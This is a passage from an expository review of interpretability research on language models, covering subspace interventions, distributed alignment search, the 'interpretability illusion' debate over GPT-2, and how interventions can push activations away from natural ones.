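In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found their subspace without using the answers. Their main task was a reverse dictionary, in which a prompt gives up to 48 descriptions with the matching words, such as "dried grape" with "raisin", followed by a new description. With 24 examples, Llama-3.1-70B gave the right word 88% of the time.

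To find the subspace, they fitted a separate projection for each of layers 38 to 79 so that the projected activations for each concept matched as closely as possible across layers. To decide how many dimensions to keep, they shuffled the concepts independently in each layer and kept only the dimensions where the original data matched more closely than the shuffled data. This left 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions.

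Xu and colleagues corrupted the prompt in three ways, then replaced the part of the activation in the subspace with the same part from the intact prompt. They measured how much of the correct word's lost log-probability this restored. At the best layers, around 40 to 42, it restored 91% when the descriptions in the examples were wrong, 88% when the words in the examples were wrong, and 98% when the final description was wrong. Random subspaces of the same size restored far less.

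They also tested keeping only Ph. The model's performance stayed close to normal across most layers and got worse only in the last few. Attention could explain part of this, since it can restore missing information but has few layers left to do so after a late deletion. It can't be the whole explanation, because keeping a random subspace of equal size preserved much less performance. Removing the subspace lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, but performance did not collapse, so the model must have other ways to reach the answer.

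One experiment moved the difference between two concepts from one context to another. A context is a particular set of examples, and each has its own subspace, with basis W₁ for context 1 and W₂ for context 2. Suppose the prompt in context 2 describes a raisin and the researchers want the model to answer "ukulele".

- On a training set of concepts, they fit an orthogonal matrix Q that lines up the concepts' positions in the first subspace with their positions in the second.
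- In context 1, they calculate the offset from raisin to ukulele inside the subspace: Δ = W₁ᵀ(h_ukulele − h_raisin). Neither concept was in the training set.
- In context 2, they add the translated offset to the activation for raisin: h′ = h_raisin + W₂QΔ.

If the two contexts are the same, Q is unnecessary and this becomes the ordinary replacement formula. Otherwise, the formula works only if the concepts are in similar positions relative to each other in both contexts.

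The intervention worked best around layer 44, where it increased the log-odds of the new word over the old one by 17.1 on average, multiplying the odds by about 27 million. The odds of "ukulele" after a description of a raisin start out tiny, so this increase is less dramatic than it looks, and it doesn't show how often the new word became the model's top answer. It is more informative that the effect was close to that of a swap within one context and far larger than that of random subspaces. The two contexts differed only in their examples, so the result is little evidence of transfer to other tasks or phrasings.

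Xu and colleagues found similar patterns on four other tasks, including antonyms and capitals, but weaker effects in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-3B, random subspaces often did as well as the conceptual one. The researchers suggest that smaller models use more diffuse representations, but the size of the subspace is a simpler explanation. A random subspace is a useful control only when it is a small part of the whole space, and in Qwen2.5-3B the subspace had 1,537 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. A random subspace of that size captures on average three quarters of the squared length of any change, compared with 14% for the size used in the 70-billion-parameter model.

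Each study found a subspace in which many relations or words have different positions. Their success supports a claim about where the model stores this information, but neither study isolates a direction for a single concept such as France.

### When any network fits any algorithm

Tang et al. and Xu et al. derived their subspaces from statistics of the activations, but DAS searches directly for a subspace on which swaps succeed. The search has a lot of freedom even when limited to rotations, which the underlying theory does not require. Choosing a 73-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space involves 73 × 4,023, or about 294,000, free parameters.

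Under the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on parts of the network have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm's variables. Any invertible function φ can define these parts. Researchers apply φ to two activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse of φ to return to an ordinary activation.

Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on φ, a perfect match always exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, provided that five assumptions hold:

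- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because φ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so φ can map that activation to coordinates where one holds the value of the hypothesised variable and the spare ones hold everything else. A swap produces a new combination of coordinates, which the inverse of φ can map to any activation that leads the later layers to the predicted answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The swap therefore succeeds whether or not the network computed the variable.

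An existence proof doesn't show that researchers would find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. On the sameness task, rotations gave high interchange accuracy in the first two layers of a trained network and much lower accuracy in the third. Non-linear maps, built from reversible neural networks, gave almost perfect accuracy in all three layers. A conclusion that the network no longer used the variables by the third layer would therefore have depended on the choice of map. The most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy in an untrained network with random weights.

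They repeated the experiment with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Anna". The hypothesised variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If the giver in the source sentence is the first person named, the swap should change the answer to "Ben". Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet non-linear maps achieved perfect interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the two small trained models that couldn't do the task, though less accurately.

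These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In an untrained model, the map must perform the computation that a researcher using the test would attribute to the network. Interchange accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the map or the network performs the computation, even when it is measured on held-out pairs.

As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the rotation's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start. This suggests that rotations mostly detect something the model has learned. But the rotation's accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, so the rotation may also have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues add that other researchers have sometimes obtained above-chance results when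 applying causal abstraction methods to random models.

They conclude that limiting the map to rotations assumes the model represents the variable linearly, which is often part of what researchers want to find out. Removing the limit makes success uninformative, and no principle determines how much complexity to allow in between. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise an explicit trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy.

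### Limits on the map, and success on new inputs

In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and its odd consequence that, with unlimited maps, such a network implements every algorithm for its task. They point out that the match provides control, since someone who had the map could produce any change in behaviour that the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation in this minimal sense explains the network's behaviour.

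They illustrate this with a circuit for the sameness task that has two internal variables, one recording whether the first pair matches and the other holding the final answer. Neither records whether the second pair matches, but you can infer this from whether the two variables agree. Relabelling can therefore make the circuit appear to compare two separate judgements. However, to change only the judgement about the first pair, researchers must set one variable and change how the circuit computes the other. Most people would hesitate to say that the circuit really uses the two-judgement method.

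Geiger and colleagues argue that this hesitation arises because researchers want explanations to predict behaviour they have not seen, including behaviour on new versions of the task and after further training. If a child solves the sameness task with shapes and faces by making two judgements and comparing them, we would expect the child to manage it with arrows too. An arbitrary map does not support this kind of prediction, but a map that follows the system's own encoding might, because new inputs would then activate the same variables.

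This gives a reason to limit the map, and some reason to prefer linear maps. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as deciding whether a price lies in a given range when the currency changes. They say they know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some variables need several dimensions. They don't treat linearity as a general rule, and expect the right limits to differ between kinds of system and task.

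The argument about generalisation is the more useful part of the reply, because researchers can test it without first settling how models encode concepts. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps learned for the Pythia models had low interchange accuracy when the training and test sentences shared no names. On the same task, accuracy had been perfect for held-out pairs that could reuse names from training. "Held-out" can mean anything from a new pairing of familiar inputs to entirely new subjects, and only a test on new subjects would have shown that these maps did not generalise. For a France direction, the corresponding test would use cities that appeared in no training pair, as source or as target.

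### Untrained networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also proposes using random networks as a routine check. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found statistically significant responses in parts of its brain, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making thousands of comparisons.

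The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem. In a small demonstration, it feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. A classifier on the activations predicts whether each review is positive better than chance, and many individual components correlate with the label at the usual significance threshold. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove most of these correlations. It would not help with a result such as Sutter and colleagues' 80% on the sameness task, which is far above the 50% expected from guessing but is no evidence of what a network has learned.

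The remedy is to rerun the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and to compare the original result with that score instead of chance. If DAS reached 85% on a trained network and 80% on an untrained one, only the five-point difference could be due to training. Retraining the subspace for the random network matters because the aim is to measure how much the search can achieve by itself. For classifiers, this comparison eliminates some false discoveries and considerably shrinks many of the remaining effects.

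Instead of randomising the model completely, researchers can reset a single block of layers, apply a random rotation to a representation, or use checkpoints from partway through training. Sutter and colleagues compared checkpoints from the training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and this comparison distinguished the rotation from the non-linear maps.

The control is most useful for methods that train a map to succeed. It would add less to the experiments on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, because neither subspace came from a search for successful swaps and an untrained model would have no in-context performance to recover. The main uncertainty in those experiments is what information the subspace carries, which can't be resolved by testing a random network.

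*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the comparison with a random baseline "a low bar". Trained networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations may all do better than the baseline. A swap on a trained network can also succeed by activating a pathway that is dormant on normal inputs.

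## The dispute over subspaces that work only when intervened on

A replacement test can succeed along a direction that seems to play no part in the model's normal processing. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained how this can happen, found an example in GPT-2, and called it an interpretability illusion. A group including the developers of DAS rejected the label, arguing that the example reveals a fact about the geometry of activations and that the standard check for such illusions also flags good directions as illusory.

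### How two inactive directions combine

A direction needs two properties to pass a replacement test. The source and target activations must differ along it, or the swap changes nothing, and the later layers must respond when the activation moves along it. Makelov and colleagues observed that a direction can get these properties from two unrelated parts:

- A causally disconnected direction has no effect on the output, whatever value researchers give it, but its value may differ from one input to another.
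- A dormant direction hardly varies on normal inputs, so swapping its value between them does almost nothing. An unusual value would change the output.

A causally disconnected direction and a dormant direction each fail the test alone, but their sum can pass it. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a number x and computes the activation h = x·w₁, where w₁ = (1, 0, 1). It then outputs the dot product of h with w₂ = (0, 2, 1). The activation is always (x, 0, x), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first coordinate is causally disconnected because its weight in w₂ is zero. The second is dormant because it is always zero but has a weight of 2. The third appears to carry x to the output.

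Let the target be x = 1 and the source x′ = 5, with activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A successful replacement should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction replaced | Target's activation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Dormant, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of disconnected and dormant, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

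For the sum, the dot products with the target and source are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Their difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by the direction gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The third coordinate keeps the target's value of 1. The output changes because replacing the value along this direction adds half of the difference in the disconnected coordinate to the dormant one, giving it a value of 2, which it never has on normal inputs. If researchers replaced both the disconnected and dormant coordinates as a two-dimensional subspace, each would get its natural value from the source, so the activation would be (5, 0, 1) and the output would stay at 1. A replacement that succeeds along one direction can therefore fail when the subspace is enlarged.

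Intervening along a direction at an angle α to the disconnected one changes the dormant coordinate in proportion to cos α · sin α. The effect is therefore strongest at 45 degrees, where the direction is an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions.

### Finding the pattern in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the indirect object identification task, in which a prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the prompt ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced this behaviour to particular attention heads, the separate units that make up attention. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal at the last token that indicates whether the repeated name, John, was the first or second person named. Heads in layers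 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS on this MLP block's hidden activation, the 3,072 numbers between its two matrices, to train a direction for the position of the repeated name. The second matrix, W, converts these numbers into the 768 that the block adds to the residual stream. Because W outputs fewer numbers than it takes in, the hidden activation can change in many directions without altering the output. These causally disconnected directions form the nullspace of W, which has at least 2,304 dimensions. The directions perpendicular to the nullspace form the rowspace.

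Any trained direction is the sum of a nullspace part and a rowspace part. If its effect depends on variation in the nullspace, replacing the activation along the rowspace part alone should have much less effect.

The source and target prompts differed only in the order of "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause. If a swap transfers the position signal, the model should attend to the wrong name and answer "John". To measure this, Makelov and colleagues subtracted the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" and calculated the fractional logit difference decrease:

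1 − (difference after the swap) / (difference before the swap).

A value of 0% means no change, and values above 100% mean the model tends to prefer "John". They also reported interchange accuracy, which here is the share of swaps after which the model answered with the repeated name.

| Part replaced | Logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
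| Trained direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP block, replacing one direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by almost half, while replacing the whole hidden activation slightly increased it. Removing the direction's nullspace part, which has no effect of its own, eliminated most of the direction's effect. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture in the toy network.

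Makelov and colleagues also measured what the block added to the residual stream along a direction that the later heads use. This contribution depended only weakly on the order of the names on normal prompts, but strongly and in the opposite way after a swap. The test prompts used new names, objects and places in a template absent from training, so the direction was not specific to the training sentences.

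A 100-dimensional subspace behaved similarly. Swapping it in the MLP block reduced the logit difference by 62%. When Makelov and colleagues split each of its directions into nullspace and rowspace parts and replaced the resulting 200-dimensional subspace, the logit difference fell by only 17%. The toy network showed the same failure when replacing both coordinates eliminated the effect.

The direction in the residual stream looks much more like one the model uses. Every direction there can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues took the rowspace to be the 192 dimensions that three of the later heads use to determine where to attend. Removing the nullspace part made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Only the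 heads in layers 7 and 8 that supply the position signal wrote different values along it for the two name orders.

### Why other MLP blocks may contain such directions

Makelov and colleagues expect the same result wherever an unused MLP block lies between components that communicate through the residual stream. In GPT-2, the block's output matrix W can write to any direction in the residual stream, so some direction in the block's hidden activations must produce the direction that later components use. This hidden direction is dormant if the block normally plays no part in the task. The block also receives the information that earlier components added to the residual stream. Much of that information can still be read from the nullspace of W after the nonlinear function, and this provides the disconnected direction.

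This argument does not depend on what the block has learned, so Makelov and colleagues tested it on an MLP block with random weights. They trained a direction in that block and added the effect of each swap to the real block's output. These swaps reduced the logit difference more than swaps along the direction in the real block. This supports their interpretation, because a random block can't have learned to represent the position of a name.

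They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts from eight relations, they trained a separate direction to change the model's answer. For example, one was trained to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by swapping in a value from the Colosseum. Many of the swaps changed the answer, but replacing the rowspace part alone or the whole hidden activation had almost no effect.

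This is closely related to rank-one fact editing, which changes a fact permanently by adding a simple matrix to W:

W′ = W + abᵀ

For any hidden activation h, the edit adds (b · h)a to the block's output. A swap along a direction v adds [v · (h_s − h_t)]Wv to the output for the target. If a equals the vector added by the swap and b · h_t = 1, the edit makes exactly the same change at the target token. Every swap along one direction in an MLP block therefore has a matching edit. Unlike a swap, an edit applies at every token, but this made a negligible difference to the answers in tests on GPT-2 XL.

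Makelov and colleagues also went in the other direction, approximating edits made with ROME, a standard rank-one method. They approximated each edit by setting an activation's component along a vector to zero, where the vector could have any length. The approximations were close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the nullspace part of the vector, the intervention almost completely stopped raising the probability of the new object.

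This helps explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that editing a fact can work in layers that do not appear to store it. An edit is meant to change the model, so using a dormant pathway is acceptable, but a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the rowspace comparison to the toy network's third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), which the original paper treats as genuine. The rowspace of w₂ contains only multiples of (0, 2, 1), so (0, 0, 1) splits into a rowspace part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a nullspace part, (0, −0.4, 0.8).

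With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its dot product with the rowspace part is 0.8. Multiplying the rowspace part by 0.8 gives (0, 0.32, 0.16), so the target's activation becomes (1, 0.32, 1.16) and the output is 1.8. The full direction raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5, but the rowspace part alone raises it by only 0.8. This is 80% less than the full effect, so the comparison would classify the genuine direction as an illusion.

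The calculation depends on leaving the rowspace part at its original length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this part to length one, and say that this would make the apparent illusion larger. Here, rescaling instead restores the whole effect. The rescaled part is (0, 2, 1)/√5, so the target's activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5.

Even with rescaling, the toy network is still a poor test of the comparison. Every direction that affects this network's output has the same rescaled rowspace part, so the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 would pass too. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect and the supposedly genuine one only 20%, so the comparison ranks them in the wrong order. GPT-2 has many more directions in its rowspace, and there the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5% when the rescaled part was used. The calculation by Wu and colleagues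 therefore gives a reason not to treat the comparison as a definition of an illusion, but it does not refute the GPT-2 result.

They also argue more generally that there is no reason to expect natural activations to avoid the nullspace. Every activation in the toy network is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), and 90% of its squared length lies in the nullspace of w₂. A direction that tracks variation in the activations will often have a large component in the nullspace, even if the model uses that direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that replacing individual neurons replaces the subspace spanned by their axes, so the argument also applies to tests without a trained direction. Wu and colleagues agree that cases like the one in the MLP block will be common, but regard them as possible evidence of latent causal structure.

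They also doubt that the experiment on names found anything in the MLP block. GPT-2 small answered about 91% of the prompts correctly, so they take the interchange accuracy of 4.2% to mean that the search failed. In their earlier work on Alpaca, a larger model, DAS reached about 85% even on test inputs unlike the training data. Their replication gave 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, and they conclude that the block carries hardly any information about name position.

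Wu and colleagues argue that the logit measure can hide such a failure. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 with only two options, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but the example starts from nearly even odds. In the GPT-2 experiment, the average logit difference was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% reduction from there leaves odds of about 6 to 1.

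Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of this size matters because several components usually contribute to an answer. Four heads supply the position signal, so changing one of them might not change the answer either. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues trained DAS on individual heads in layer 8, interchange accuracy was 0% for each head alone but about 48% for the output of all the heads together. A low interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a single component has no role. But anyone who used interchange accuracy as the main measure would find the direction in the MLP block unconvincing.

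The reply is strongest on the factual experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Each direction only had to make the model return the source's answer, and many directions might do that without representing location or any other relation. A direction trained on many cities and tested on new ones could behave differently. This objection does not undermine the link to rank-one editing, because such edits also target one fact at a time.

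### Whether the toy network has a genuine direction

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions in their toy network is artificial, because it depends on the choice of basis, the set of axes used to describe the activations. They give another set of perpendicular unit vectors:

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

For an activation (x, 0, x), the dot product with d₁ is x/√2 and the output weight along d₁ is √2, so d₁ now carries x to the output. d₂ varies with x but has an output weight of zero, so it is disconnected. d₃ has a non-zero output weight but is always zero on normal inputs, so it is dormant. The original third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions, about −0.82d₂ + 0.58d₃. The genuine and illusory directions have swapped roles, although the network is the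 same.

Wu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity with the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1). Their contributions to the output are x, −x and x, which sum to x. On this description, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory does carry the input, but another direction cancels its contribution. A swap that changes only one of them breaks the cancellation.

The mathematics of the toy network doesn't determine which description is right, so the argument about GPT-2 has to rely on other evidence. Makelov and colleagues treat MLP blocks and attention heads as meaningful units because earlier studies found that these components tend to have different functions. A rotation that made the MLP direction look genuine would have to mix the block's activations with those of other components. They also think it unlikely that every MLP block between two communicating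 components contains strong signals that cancel almost perfectly, especially since random weights give the same result.

This seems a good reason to conclude that the layer 8 MLP block does not help GPT-2 identify the name. But that conclusion is a judgement about the most likely explanation, and Makelov and colleagues admit they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation to check it against. Testing such a judgement directly would require a network with a known pathway built into it by researchers.

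### What to check after a successful replacement

The two groups disagreed about the word "illusion" but obtained much the same results. DAS found a convincing direction for name position in the residual stream, and the MLP block contributed little to the normal behaviour. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper. That version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), recommends looking for directions in the residual stream and validating them with more than their effect on the output.

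Replacing the whole activation at the same site is a simple check that needs no training. In GPT-2's MLP block, it immediately raised doubts, because replacing the whole activation had no positive effect while replacing one part of it did. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains the discrepancy with a small calculation. When researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of replacing each part add up approximately to the effect of replacing the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together lower the output. In the toy network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and the third coordinate raises it by 4, for a total of 4.

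A direction should not be rejected only because replacing it has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream, yet it passed the other checks. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most such excesses to training objectives that keep rewarding larger effects. In 14 models, they trained DAS on the last activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. With the usual objective, the median DAS effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of replacing the whole activation, depending on the model. With an objective that aimed for the correct effect, the median deviation from that effect was 3.0%. Researchers who want to measure how much a direction contributes, rather than how far it can push the output, should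 therefore train it towards a target effect.

The site of the intervention matters because information can bypass an MLP block along the residual stream, so the block's hidden activation may contain a signal that the model never takes from there. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is a safer site because everything earlier layers pass forward at that token has to go through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and looks for subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, rather than those with the largest effect. This should rule out subspaces that mix a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

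Intervening on the residual stream does not remove the risk entirely, because the activation at one token position is a bottleneck only for that position, and later attention can still draw on the others. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared trained directions with whole-activation replacements at 18,221 sites in the residual streams of six small models, counting each task separately. At 4,300 of these sites, swapping the direction had a significant effect, but replacing the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in the most favourable context they tried. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. Across all the sites, preventing the swap from changing later attention removed 58% of the amount by which the direction's effect exceeded the whole activation's. Some directions evidently work by increasing attention to a position that would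 otherwise receive little.

If the site is inside an MLP block, researchers should also compare the direction's effect with that of its rowspace part, rescaled to length one. If the effect is much smaller with the rowspace part alone, it relies on variation that normally doesn't affect the block's output. This is a reason for suspicion, and the whole-activation test and a comparison of the block's output before and after the swap can strengthen or weaken it. A large nullspace part without such a drop is not a concern. All these checks should use inputs held out from training, and researchers should report both the change in the logits and how often the answer changes.

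## Telling natural from unnatural success in an intervention

A successful replacement test is evidence about a model's normal processing only if the later layers process the edited activation much as they process ordinary ones. They may not do so when an edit creates an activation that the model never produces by itself, as with the disconnected and dormant directions in GPT-2. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues study this problem for interventions in general. They use "divergence" to mean any shift of an activation away from those the model naturally produces.

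### How a swap can leave the natural region

Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 5 around the point (0, 0). The points (4, 1) and (1, 4) are both inside it, about 4.1 from the centre. Replacing the first coordinate of (1, 4) with that of (4, 1) gives (4, 4), which is about 5.7 from the centre and so outside the disc. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but no natural activation combines them. In the worst case, (5, 0) and (0, 5) give (5, 5), whose distance from the centre is √2 times the radius.

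Rotating the axes, as DAS does, would not help, because a disc has the same shape at every angle. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex regions (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points), only a box with sides parallel to the axes is sure to contain the result of every swap between its points. In such a box, each value of one coordinate occurs with each value of the others. A swap is therefore sure to stay natural only if the concept varies independently of everything else in the activation. Location in France doesn't vary independently, because it tends to go with French-looking spelling. Giving Hamburg a French location combines it with German-looking spelling, which fits Strasbourg but few other cities.

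Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three common methods. They added a difference of averages to activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, repeating an experiment on how models link entities to their attributes. They also passed activations of the same model through a sparse autoencoder, and they ran DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. They compared edited with natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. By this measure, all three methods produced activations that were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This was true even of the autoencoder, whose output is meant to copy the original activation.

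Steering in a straight line can also cause divergence if the natural activations lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes such a curve for number distributions with different means. Moving an activation in a straight line between two parts of the curve gave predictions far from the intended kind of distribution, while following the curve kept them much closer.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

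Divergence does not by itself invalidate a result. Grant and colleagues call it harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, changing an activation along a direction in a weight matrix's nullspace doesn't change the matrix's output. Similarly, if a nonlinear layer responds only to whether a value is positive, changing that value from 3 to 1 has no effect, even if the rest of the activation normally occurs with a 3.

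Divergence is pernicious if it undermines the claim the researchers want to make. The main way this happens is through a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that receives four numbers and has three units:

- Unit 1 outputs max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5).
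- Unit 2 outputs max(0, h₂ − 0.5).
- Unit 3 outputs max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a class B activation should turn it into class A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
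|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited (0, 0, 1, 0), now (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited (0, 0, 1, 1), now (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the edit of (0, 0, 1, 0) works only through unit 3, which no natural activation turns on. The edit of (0, 0, 1, 1) works through unit 1, at a value that class A normally produces.

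Grant and colleagues propose projecting the edited activation back onto the natural region for class A, which they take to be the line between class A's two activations. This moves (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are off and the edit no longer succeeds. They conclude that the success depended on divergence. However, the other edited activation projects to the same point, so it also fails, even though it used an ordinary unit. The projection is a poor test here because the midpoint of the line is not a natural activation and the circuit doesn't assign it to class A. Limiting each unit to the values it has for natural class A activations would separate the two edits, because it would switch off unit 3 and leave unit 1 unchanged.

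An edit can also cause what Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioural changes, which are side effects that appear only in some contexts. They extend the circuit with a third class, C, and an input for the context. The edit through unit 3 still gives class A when the context value is below 0.75, but a value of 0.8 changes the answer to C. Without the edit, no context value below 1 produces class C. Researchers who tested the edit only at context values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

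### Training an intervention to stay near natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss, which they call the counterfactual latent loss:

½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

Here ĥ is the edited activation, and c is the average of natural activations that have the combination of values the edit should produce. If the edit changes Hamburg's country to France, c might be an average over French cities with German-looking names. The loss is smallest when ĥ equals c.

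In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In a simulated task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues applied the loss only within the trained subspace and left out the usual DAS loss. This reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and interchange accuracy was above 99% with either loss. The resulting directions also worked better on classes held out of training. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence was associated with lower accuracy on held-out classes and accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. But the runs used different losses, which could also have affected transfer in ways unrelated to divergence.

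The method needs natural examples of the right combination, which can be scarce. Grant and colleagues found few in the existing data for the language model and had to generate an input for each intervention. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) instead trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic samples, on a language model's activations and uses it to keep steered activations natural. Both approaches reduce harmless as well as pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

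### Planting hidden pathways in real models

Detecting pernicious divergence in a real model is difficult because nobody knows which interventions succeeded for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). In their gender task, the model continues prompts such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In their agreement task, it continues prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". An intervention succeeds if the model switches to the answer that fits the source prompt.

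The planted units sit in an MLP block two or four layers after the intervention. Each computes

a = max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the block's input at the last token and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs exactly zero on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. Suppose the largest value is 4, the standard deviation is 1 and b is 4.5. An edit that raises u · x to 5.5 would then give the unit an output of 1, which changes the difference between the two answers' scores by about 3.

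Each modified model has 24 such units. Half respond to directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can trigger them by moving too far. The other half respond to directions with little natural variation, like the dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described. Liu and Chen built four families of pathway, which differ in how the planted units affect the answer:

- Silent: the units are new neurons that write directly to the answer scores.
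- Hijack: the units drive one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer.
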